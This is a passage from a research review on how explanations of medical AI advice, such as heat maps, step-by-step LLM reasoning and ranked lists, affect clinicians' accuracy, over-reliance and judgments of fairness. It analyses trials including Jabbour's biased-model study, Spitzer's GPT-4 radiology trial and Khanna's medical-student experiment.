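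The form of the explanation also matters. In *Explaining Models* (2019), a criminal-justice experiment by Dodge and colleagues, explanations that compared similar cases or showed which changes would alter the result were better at exposing unequal treatment. Lists of every feature and its influence made people more confident that they understood the model, and they then considered it fairer. Participants also applied different standards of fairness. Some thought the software was impartial because it followed its algorithm, while others thought such a decision needed a human element.

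Binns and colleagues ran three experiments in which lay people read about unfavourable decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. The style of explanation affected perceived justice mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw only one style, differences between the stories masked any effect. The single-style result is probably the better guide to healthcare, because a patient would normally see one explanation.

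### Students judging medical decisions

Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, used healthcare scenarios, but their participants were 25 university students. Each student completed 18 short online tasks. In half of them, a simulated AI set the monthly price of someone's health insurance based on their age, gender, exercise, drinking and smoking. In the other half, it decided whether a patient should be treated immediately or wait for the next free appointment.

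The tasks came with no explanation, with similar and contrasting cases, or with the importance of each feature. In some tasks, the researchers told students nothing about the system's fairness. In others, they said that it treated similar men and women alike, or that it did not (for instance, that men paid 30 euros more than women with a similar profile). After each task, the students rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that the system treated female and male applicants fairly.

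Students gave higher ratings with either kind of explanation than with none. The reported test statistics imply a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations when students learned that the system favoured one gender, as one would hope.

Even when students knew that the system favoured one gender, they rated it about half a standard deviation fairer if they saw the importance of each feature, although this explanation did not remove the 30-euro difference. Similar and contrasting cases had no detectable effect in this condition, and neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect when students believed the system was fair. However, the experiment found no significant evidence that the effect of explanations depended on the fairness statement, so these differences between conditions may be noise.

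The analysis also treated the 450 ratings as independent, although they came from only 25 students. If explanations strongly impressed a few students and left the rest unmoved, the results look more certain than they are. Every student saw every combination of explanation and fairness statement, which may have made the study's purpose easy to guess.

### What clinicians think is fair

No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations, step-by-step or otherwise, change how fair clinicians consider a medical AI. Researchers who work with clinicians have measured other things. In their breast-imaging experiment, for example, Rezaeian and colleagues measured trust. The healthcare professionals in Spain who ranked algorithmic bias above explainability were describing their concerns about medical AI in general, and did not rate the fairness of a particular system with and without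 explanations.

The students' ratings can't stand in for clinicians' judgments. Research on procedural justice is mostly about people affected by a decision, whereas a clinician applies the advice to a patient and is responsible for the result. Clinicians also know more about which factors are medically relevant. A student might object to a system that takes a patient's age into account, but a doctor would expect age to affect the risk of pneumonia.

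It is hard to predict whether step-by-step reasoning would make an AI seem more or less fair to doctors. A doctor who reads reasoning that cites only clinical findings may conclude that nothing improper influenced the answer, although the model could have left something out. If the reasoning mentions the patient's ethnicity, the doctor may become suspicious even when the mention is medically sound.

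### Biased advice with heat maps

Explanations could also let clinicians catch a biased model before it harms a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch biased models.

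Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online experiment. Each participant read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they made separate judgments on pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). The first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 participants saw explanations with the AI's advice and 231 saw the advice alone.

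The AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. In three of the six cases the scores came from a standard model, and in the other three one of the scores was biased. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biases, and each participant encountered one of them. One model gave a high heart-failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, another gave a high pneumonia score to everyone aged 80 or over, and a third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Participants did not know whether they were seeing a standard or a biased model. Those in the explanation group saw a Grad-CAM heat map over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50.

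| Advice | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points, far more than the standard model raised it. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a gain that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. With the standard model, heat maps raised accuracy by 1.5 points, nearly the same amount. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model.

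The biased models mainly lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. One would expect this from models that gave high scores to people who weren't ill. The registered measure pools all three judgments about each patient, and only one of the three scores was biased, so accuracy on the affected diagnosis probably fell by much more than 11 points.

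### Why the clinicians missed it

The researchers had designed the explanations to look wrong. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heat map for the weight-biased model highlighted body fat. For the age-biased model, it highlighted bones, which lose density with age. In one of these cases, the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the model.

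One reason may be that nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone unaware of this may see a patch of colour over the collarbones as a harmless display glitch.

A heat map also requires a lot of interpretation. To detect the bias about age, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, realize that bones carry information about age, suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut to pneumonia, and then discount the score. The map helps only with the first step. The image filter would have been even harder to recognize, because it is not an object in the patient's chest that a map can highlight. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that text might work better, though the experiment did not test this. A sentence stating that the score was high because the patient was over 80 would spare the clinician most of these steps, if it gave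 the real cause.

Participants also had little chance to discover the pattern. Each saw only three cases with a biased score, and nothing on the screen showed that every patient over 80 got the same result.

The trial was limited by being an online survey of younger-than-average clinicians who treat patients in hospital. Radiologists might have read the heat maps more critically. The two-point recovery was not statistically significant, but explanations may still have a modest benefit. On the other hand, the biases were crude and the explanations unusually revealing. A real model might be slightly less accurate for older patients instead of wrong about all of them in the same way. That bias would do less damage in each case but would be harder to spot.

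### A fair model and a wider gap

Jabbour and colleagues built the unfairness into the model. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) shows that advice can increase a disparity even when the model is about equally accurate for everyone. The system suggested a diagnosis without explaining it, so the experiment tested the effects of AI advice in general.

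In the main comparison, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs, drawn from a collection of 364 images of 46 diseases. Participants could list up to three diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to add it, put it first or ignore it. Without the AI's help, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of images and primary care physicians for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Diseases can also look different on dark skin. For example, the rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may be brown, purple or black on dark skin.

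The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two AI systems. One was a real model that was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. For the other, they replaced many of the model's wrong suggestions with right ones, raising its accuracy to 84%. On the eight most common diseases in the collection, the real model raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36%, and primary care physicians' from 13% to 22%. The improved version added about eight more percentage points.

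But the real model also widened the primary care physicians' gap between light and dark skin by five points. There was no statistically significant increase among dermatologists. The eight-point gain from the improved version is an average over all skin tones, so it doesn't show whether better advice would close the gap. (In another experiment with skin images, a model trained under a fairness constraint narrowed it.)

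Equally good advice can produce unequal results if physicians accept it more often for some patients than for others. Suppose a physician diagnoses 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and at first gets 15 of the light-skinned patients and 12 of the dark-skinned patients right. In each group, the AI offers the right answer for 40 of the patients she got wrong. She accepts it for 12 of those with light skin but only seven of those with dark skin, because she is less sure what the disease should look like on dark skin. She now gets 27 and 19 right. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from three patients to eight.

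Groh and colleagues similarly suggest that the AI prompts physicians to consider diagnoses they hadn't thought of, and that generalists may know too little about dark skin to tell which ones to rule out. Before seeing any advice, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. No explanation of the model's output could reveal this disparity, because it arises in the physician's response.

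### One patient and many

An explanation for one patient cannot show how a system performs across patients. The skin-cancer system in the earlier example, which misses half of the melanomas on dark skin, may have been trained on too few of them. Its heat map could still centre on the mole for patients of every skin tone, and no single map would show that the system is wrong more often on dark skin.

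An explanation could also make a fair model look biased. For example, it might show that age raised a patient's predicted risk of pneumonia, which would be unfair only if the model gave age too much weight. To find out, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes for older and younger patients.

Clinicians who see a system's mistakes one at a time can't realistically make such comparisons, because they would have to remember too many cases. If a system finds 90% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin, a standard statistical test needs about 200 confirmed melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

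A defender of explanations can reply that a single case may be enough to expose an improper factor. For example, a heat map of one X-ray could highlight the hospital's label in the corner. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) supports this with experiments on images of tissue, including one in which a small artificial flaw in the images was linked to the diagnosis. A heat map revealed that the model was relying on the flaw. Accuracy figures can miss this kind of error, because a model that relies on a flaw will also do well on test images that contain it. Splitting the figures by patient group would not help if the flaw were present in every group.

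Explanations can also help researchers find out why a disparity exists. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) examined why AI that outlines the heart on MRI scans does so less well for some racial groups. The researchers trained other networks to predict from the scans whether a patient was Black or White. Heat maps pointed mainly to fat under the skin and image artefacts, not to the heart. When the researchers tested this, the networks could still predict race accurately with the heart removed from the images, but they did worse when the images were cropped tightly around the heart.

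The specialists who did this work could compare many scans and run further experiments, and they were looking for the cause of a disparity already visible in accuracy figures. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues considered one patient at a time and had no warning, and most of them did not know that such bias existed.

An experiment with lay people suggests that it matters how openly the improper factor appears. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They had deliberately trained the AI to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Charts showed how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction.

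The charts helped participants notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when the university was a proxy for it. In both versions, people who saw the charts were more inclined to accept the biased predictions. Even those who could see that gender counted against an applicant did not correct for it. The participants were lay people judging loans, so the result may not apply to medicine. However, clinicians in the hospital trial had similar trouble with bone density and body fat, which were also proxies.

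Information about groups helped Goyal and colleagues' participants. The researchers told them how unequally the model treated men and women overall, and told some of them which universities were linked to women. When the bias operated through the university, participants then recognized the unfairness more often if they had both facts, or one of them with the charts. They also made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. Before receiving this information, each participant had seen ten profiles, in which the AI predicted repayment on time for two of five women and three of five men. That difference could easily be due to chance, so participants needed the figures for the whole model to know that it wasn't.

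The quality of explanations can differ between groups, which a reader can't detect from a single explanation. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. At one hospital, its explanations were more reliable for some surgeons than for others, depending on the size of the prostate glands they operated on (scores of about 0.54 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect). There was no difference at a second hospital, and the difference was reversed at a third.

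Researchers in several specialties therefore call for AI results to be reported separately for different patient groups. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (2026) says heat maps sometimes help radiologists catch obvious failures, but recommends reporting accuracy separately for age bands chosen in advance, because a model trained on adults may mistake a child's normal anatomy for disease. *An Exploratory Study* (2026), on language models that read urological images, recommends planned tests on patient subgroups and continued monitoring after deployment. The results of Groh and colleagues suggest that these audits should also cover the diagnoses clinicians make with the AI's help. Their model alone was almost equally accurate across skin tones, but the accuracy gap between skin tones grew when primary care physicians used it.

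## Does step-by-step reasoning lead to better diagnoses than other formats?

In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists diagnosed more accurately with step-by-step explanations than with short answers or ranked lists. However, GPT-4's diagnoses were also most accurate when it wrote out steps. Radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw short answers.

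### One case in three formats

The researchers took 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, as they would in practice. Only fully correct answers counted.

For each case, the researchers asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patient, to diagnose the patient and explain step by step, or to list and explain possible diagnoses. They left its errors in the responses.

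One case involved a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. An MRI showed a mass in the eye socket. Other scans showed swollen lymph nodes, masses in her liver and abnormally dense areas in her spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the middle layer of the eye.

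In the short answer, GPT-4 wrote that the cancer had spread and had probably started in the right eye, possibly as a choroidal melanoma, a type of uveal melanoma. In the step-by-step version, it diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye and supported this with six points about her symptoms, the mass, the spread, her blindness, the operation and how these fitted together. The ranked list did not include melanoma. GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first and suggested that the mass in the eye socket might have spread from elsewhere. It then listed lymphoma, an inflammatory pseudotumour, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a reason why each was less likely.

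The step-by-step text opens with the diagnosis, so the steps GPT-4 wrote after it could not have influenced it. Every finding the text cites was already in the case description. One point is headed as confirmation by pathology, but it cites only the removal of the eye, and the case description gives no laboratory result. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), an announcement of the trial, describes the step-by-step texts as including criteria for excluding diagnoses, but in this case only the ranked list gave reasons against the alternatives.

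### How much accuracy improved

The 101 US-based radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed all 20 cases, which gave 2,020 assessments. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of the three formats or to a group without AI.

| Format | Radiologists | Gain in accuracy over no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |
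| Short answer | 24 | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | 30 | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |

A gain of 12.2 percentage points means between two and three more correct diagnoses out of 20. The intervals for short answers and lists both include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that either format helped.

In direct comparisons, the step-by-step group was 9.7 points more accurate than the list group (interval 3.2 to 16.3) and 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group (0.3 to 14.2). The lead over the list group is fairly secure, but the lead over the short-answer group (P = 0.040) would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

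The formats ranked in the same order for specialists on cases from their own field, with gains of 13.0 points for step-by-step reasoning, 7.9 for short answers and 3.7 for lists. Among general radiologists, step-by-step reasoning was again clearly better than lists, but its lead over short answers narrowly missed statistical significance.

With only 23 to 30 radiologists per group, one group may have been more skilled by chance. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for experience, IT skills and similar traits, the step-by-step group's lead over the group without AI rose to 15.1 points. When they instead adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, the lead fell to 4.6 points. The second adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because the length of the advice depends heavily on its format.

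### Did the steps expose errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge the advice. A radiologist can check each step against her own knowledge, accept the diagnosis if the reasoning is sound and override it if a step is wrong. They tested this by counting how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, using the first diagnosis in the ranked list.

| GPT-4's output | Steps | Short answer | Ranked list |
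|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.8% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 94.0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | no cases | 25.0% | 63.3% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.4% | 30.6% | 80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a list. But they followed it just as rarely when it came as a short answer, with little or no reasoning to check. If radiologists caught errors by reading the reasoning, the short-answer group should have followed wrong advice more often than the step-by-step group.

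These rates rest on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, in five when it gave a short answer and in seven when it ranked diagnoses. The 30.4% figure therefore comes from 23 radiologists and four cases, or 92 decisions. The mistakes also differed between formats. A wrong diagnosis that nearly fits the scan is harder to reject than an absurd one, so the ranked list may have done badly partly because its errors were more plausible.

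Errors in the steps did not seem to deter radiologists, who followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). The difference is too small to suggest that errors helped, and accepting a correct diagnosis despite a poor explanation is a good outcome. The trial also can't show who changed their mind, because each radiologist gave only one diagnosis, with the advice already on the screen.

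The same figures give a rough idea of where the lead over the short answer came from. With steps, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and the percentages imply that radiologists followed about 92% of that right advice, so they reached a right diagnosis by agreeing with GPT-4 in about 74% of all assessments. With short answers, GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases and radiologists followed about 89% of its right advice, so they reached a right diagnosis this way in about 67% of assessments. That gap of seven points accounts for essentially the whole lead, which leaves almost no part of it to radiologists catching more of GPT-4's mistakes. By this estimate, about four and a half of the seven points came from GPT-4 being right more often and the rest from radiologists accepting more of its right answers.

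Radiologists who override a wrong diagnosis may still not find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below GPT-4's 80% and would have done better by accepting all of its diagnoses. The group rejected about 28 right diagnoses and overrode about 64 wrong ones. To end up less accurate than GPT-4, it can have reached the right answer in fewer than about 28 of those 64 overrides.

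### Better advice or a better display?

Because GPT-4's diagnoses varied with the prompt, the step-by-step group might have done best simply because it received the best advice. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with short answers and 13 with ranked lists.

In one of two checks, Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were still about 1.7 times those with a short answer (interval 1.1 to 2.5) and 2.8 times those with a list (1.9 to 4.0). For a group that gets 70% of cases right, odds 1.7 times as high would mean getting about 80% right. This is the best evidence that the format itself mattered. But the adjustment treats all of GPT-4's wrong answers alike, however convincing they were, and is based on only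 a handful of them.

For the other check, the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues object that this check drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also cannot test whether step-by-step reasoning exposes errors, because GPT-4 must have been right in all the remaining cases. The percentages fit a set of eight cases. If GPT-4 had given wrong advice in even one of them, the list group could not have reached 95.8%, because it followed wrong advice at least 63% of the time. The check suggests only that format matters little when every format gives the right answer.

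The researchers deliberately let the accuracy of the advice vary, because a doctor who asks for steps in practice gets both a different explanation and a different diagnosis. For that doctor, it hardly matters which of the two helped. But GPT-4 got only one more case out of 20 right with steps than with short answers, which could easily be luck. Whether the explanation or the diagnosis helped also matters to a hospital designing a display. If the benefit comes from better diagnoses, the software could have the model reason at length and then show the doctor only a short answer.

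Asking clinicians for their opinions is unlikely to show which format is best. The radiologists found the three formats similarly helpful, although the list group was nearly ten points less accurate than the step-by-step group. Each radiologist saw only one format, so none of them could compare it with the others.

### Does a list narrow the diagnoses a doctor considers?

The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors use differential diagnoses to keep their minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a radiologist who sees them may stop looking for others. They cite research from the 1970s which found that a branching diagram of possible causes seems more complete when it has more branches, and that people then think less about what it omits. By contrast, a radiologist who sees a single diagnosis with its reasoning and spots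 an inconsistency is free to consider anything else.

The eye-tumour case fits this account, because the list named five diseases and left out the right one. But the right diagnosis was on the list in 16 of the 20 cases, always in first or second place. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the second was right. Radiologists followed wrong first diagnoses so often that they must have done so in some of these three cases too. Narrowing cannot explain those errors, because the right diagnosis was next on the list. The radiologists may have chosen the first diagnosis because GPT-4 had ranked it as the most likely.

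Spitzer and colleagues also say that lists lack explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but GPT-4's list in the eye-tumour case included a reason for all five diagnoses. A list with reasons may make a wrong first choice more convincing, because the reader sees four alternatives rejected.

Other experiments support part of the argument. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, physicians could give up to three diagnoses for each written case. Those shown an AI's list were more likely to give diagnoses that were on it, but they gave about as many diagnoses as physicians without a list, filling in 92.8% of the answer boxes compared with 91.9%. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* likewise found that physicians given early suggestions recorded about as many alternatives as those given none.

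*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* tested narrowing more directly, with medical students and without AI. Some students received a checklist of diagnoses, others received only a prompt to think of alternatives, and all then wrote their own lists. The right diagnosis appeared in 89% of students' lists when the checklist included it, 66% when the checklist omitted it, and 69% with the prompt alone. An incomplete checklist therefore did little or no harm. But this kind of checklist doesn't show which diagnosis best fits the patient, whereas GPT-4 ranked its five diagnoses and gave arguments for the first.

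Lists of suggestions from an LLM can also improve diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports on a 2026 study in which 12 doctors interpreted 40 brain MRI scans. The doctors gave their three leading diagnoses, then revised them after seeing suggestions that GPT-4.1 had based on their written findings. The suggestions improved accuracy, mainly among less experienced readers. The study did not compare lists with other formats, so step-by-step reasoning might have helped more.

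### Evidence from newer models

No published trial appears to have compared all three formats again with a newer model. Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Their paper dates the experiment to November and December 2025, but *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, a preprint from March 2025, reports the same results, so the experiment must be older.

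The closest evidence comes from a chest imaging study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers assessed 100 cases with diagnoses and written reasons from an LLM. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, which worked from the images, was right in 27%.

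Higher-quality reasoning was associated with 21% lower odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion, but also with 71% higher odds that they would accept a wrong one. In one case, the LLM mistook a benign-looking growth on the lining of the lung for a synovial sarcoma. Its reasoning described the position of the mass and how it took up contrast dye, and scored four out of five for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

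If good reasoning helped doctors catch errors, we would expect the opposite. However, the study did not randomly assign readers to different formats. Mistakes that come with good reasoning may also be closer to the truth, which would make them harder to reject whatever format the LLM used.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar pattern with cited sources. They had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer. The accuracy of the physicians' own answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

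| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and a physician who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously. Everyone saw the sources, so the experiment can't show whether sources worked better than steps or a bare answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in another experiment, which used skin images, clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation.

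*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) argues that showing physicians a model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. In a primary care clinic, the model's confidence during its reasoning rose as a conversation went on but was not associated with its accuracy. The researchers did not show the reasoning to the physicians, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment. The confidence result is a reason not to use a model's confidence as a guide, but a physician could still find a factual mistake in the reasoning. The length may be the more serious problem in practice. The radiologists in the trial had no time limit and read texts of about 190 words.

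More accurate models would also change which errors matter most. If a model were right in 95 of 100 cases and doctors responded as the step-by-step group did, they would reject about seven correct diagnoses and follow one or two wrong ones. Most of the harm would then come from under-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that ranked lists may suit such models, but their list group rejected correct advice more often than the step-by-step group did.

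### A cleaner trial

A trial that tests only the format would give every group the same main diagnosis for each case. A model could diagnose each patient once, then write a short answer, a step-by-step explanation and a ranked list that all put this diagnosis first. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of naming alternatives, researchers would need four displays: one diagnosis or five, each with and without detailed reasoning. They could also match the lengths of the two detailed texts, because a longer text may seem more thorough or make people slow down.

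Asking radiologists for a diagnosis both before and after the advice would show who changed their mind. But it might make the advice less helpful, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped most when doctors saw them before forming a first impression. If each radiologist used every format on different cases, chance differences in skill between groups would matter less.

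The trial would also need many more wrong diagnoses. If doctors followed 30% of wrong advice given as a short answer and 20% of wrong advice given with steps, a standard test would need about 290 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. Spitzer and colleagues had 92 with steps and 120 with short answers.

Researchers could also introduce errors into the steps while keeping the diagnosis the same. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) takes this approach outside medicine, using reasoning that is incomplete, inconsistent or partly invented. It also varies how confident the reasoning sounds. If radiologists check the steps, they should be more wary when one is false, whether the tone is confident or hesitant.

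## What do explanations do when the AI is right, and when it is wrong?

Explanations usually make people follow an AI's advice more closely, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. The benefit is easier to measure than the harm, because most experiments include few cases of wrong advice.

### Fifteen cases, with and without reasons

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations affected 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China, when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Each student read 15 short cases, each with five drugs to choose from, one of them right. The paper calls these options diagnoses. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the five options, saw the AI's advice and then divided the points again, for a total of 3,855 decisions.

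The advice came from ChatGPT-4o, which was right in 73.4% of the 817 cases in the question bank the researchers used. In a preliminary test without AI, the students got 61.7% of questions right. The researchers randomly assigned half of the students to see a short explanation with the advice. They also varied the form of the advice, so some students saw one recommended option and others saw percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another.

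Students earned the most on average by stating the probabilities they really believed. Each answer earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared gaps between the student's probabilities and the truth. A student who gave 70% to the right option and 30% to a wrong one earned 2 − 0.3² − 0.3² = 1.82 yuan. Better final answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

In this experiment, accuracy is the probability that a student gave to the correct option, not the share of cases in which they chose it.

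| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points | 4.9 to 7.7 |
| Wrong advice | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points | −8.0 to −1.8 |

Because the advice was right in about 73% of cases, the net gain was 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than 44% of the time.

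*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives different figures. Its abstract reports effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, while its introduction reports a net gain of 3.2 points. These are inconsistent, because effects of that size would produce a net gain of only 1.9 points. The 3.2 comes from a regression that put the effects at 6.0 and 4.4 points.

The harm is less certain than the confidence interval implies. The totals are consistent with every student receiving right advice on 11 cases and wrong advice on four, so the 4.9-point loss appears to be based on just four mistakes by ChatGPT-4o. The interval accounts for differences between students, but four other mistakes, more or less plausible than these, could have produced quite a different result.

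*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller randomized experiment with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. With so few students, the experiment could have missed an improvement of the size that Khanna and colleagues found.

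### How far should advice move a belief?

Khanna and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a student should change her mind after advice from an AI that is right 73% of the time. The calculation starts from the student's prior, the probability she gives the recommended option before she sees the advice. It then compares how likely the AI would be to recommend that option if the option were right and if it were wrong. The result is the posterior, the probability she should give the option after seeing the advice.

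Suppose a student gives drug B a 30% chance of being the right answer, and the AI recommends B. If B is right, the AI would recommend it 73% of the time. If another drug is right, the AI makes a mistake 27% of the time, and the model assumes that its mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options. It would then recommend B 6.75% of the time. The posterior is:

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 0.219 / 0.266 = 82%

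The same formula can run backwards. If the researchers know where a student started and finished, they can calculate how accurate she would have to believe the AI is for her change of mind to be rational. With a prior p and a posterior r for the recommended option, this implied accuracy is:

implied accuracy = [r(1 − p)/4] / [p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/4]

A student who moves from 30% to 85% has an implied accuracy of 0.149 / 0.194, or 77%. She has relied on the AI slightly too much. Khanna and colleagues use the same example but give an implied accuracy of about 85%, which doesn't follow from their formula. A student who believed the AI was 85% accurate would have moved to 91%.

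In the model, an explanation multiplies the weight of the advice by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway her. If this multiplier is 2, the student who started at 30% ends at 90% instead of 82%, as if the AI were 84% accurate.

Now suppose drug C was the right one and the student had given it a 50% chance. The recommendation of B alone should reduce her belief in C to 13%, and adding the explanation should reduce it to 7%. Even a rational student loses most of her accuracy when a usually reliable adviser is wrong, so following wrong advice isn't always a failure of judgment.

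### What the students' answers implied

The students relied on the AI more than its record justified, and explanations made them rely on it even more. When the advice was right, they responded as if the AI were 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%.

According to the paper's abstract, people treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. That figure covers only cases where the AI's advice was right, and the overestimate was already 10.9 points without any explanation. The researchers also told the students in the study only that the AI was more than 70% accurate. A student who took this to mean 80% would have had good reason to move further towards the AI's advice than the benchmark allows.

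Explanations mainly led students to give all advice more weight. Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, but there is little sign of this. Explanations increased the average shift towards the recommended option by about 8 points when the advice was wrong (from 47.8 to 55.5) and by only about 2 points when it was right (from 34.7 to 37.0). However, students had often favoured the right option already, which left them less room to move. The gap between right and wrong advice in implied accuracy, which takes the starting point into account, was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them.

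They also became more certain. The researchers measured certainty by squaring a student's five probabilities and adding them up, which gives 0.2 for someone with no idea and 1 for someone who is sure. After wrong advice, the average was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one. A doctor who is sure of a wrong answer may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, though the experiment did not test this.

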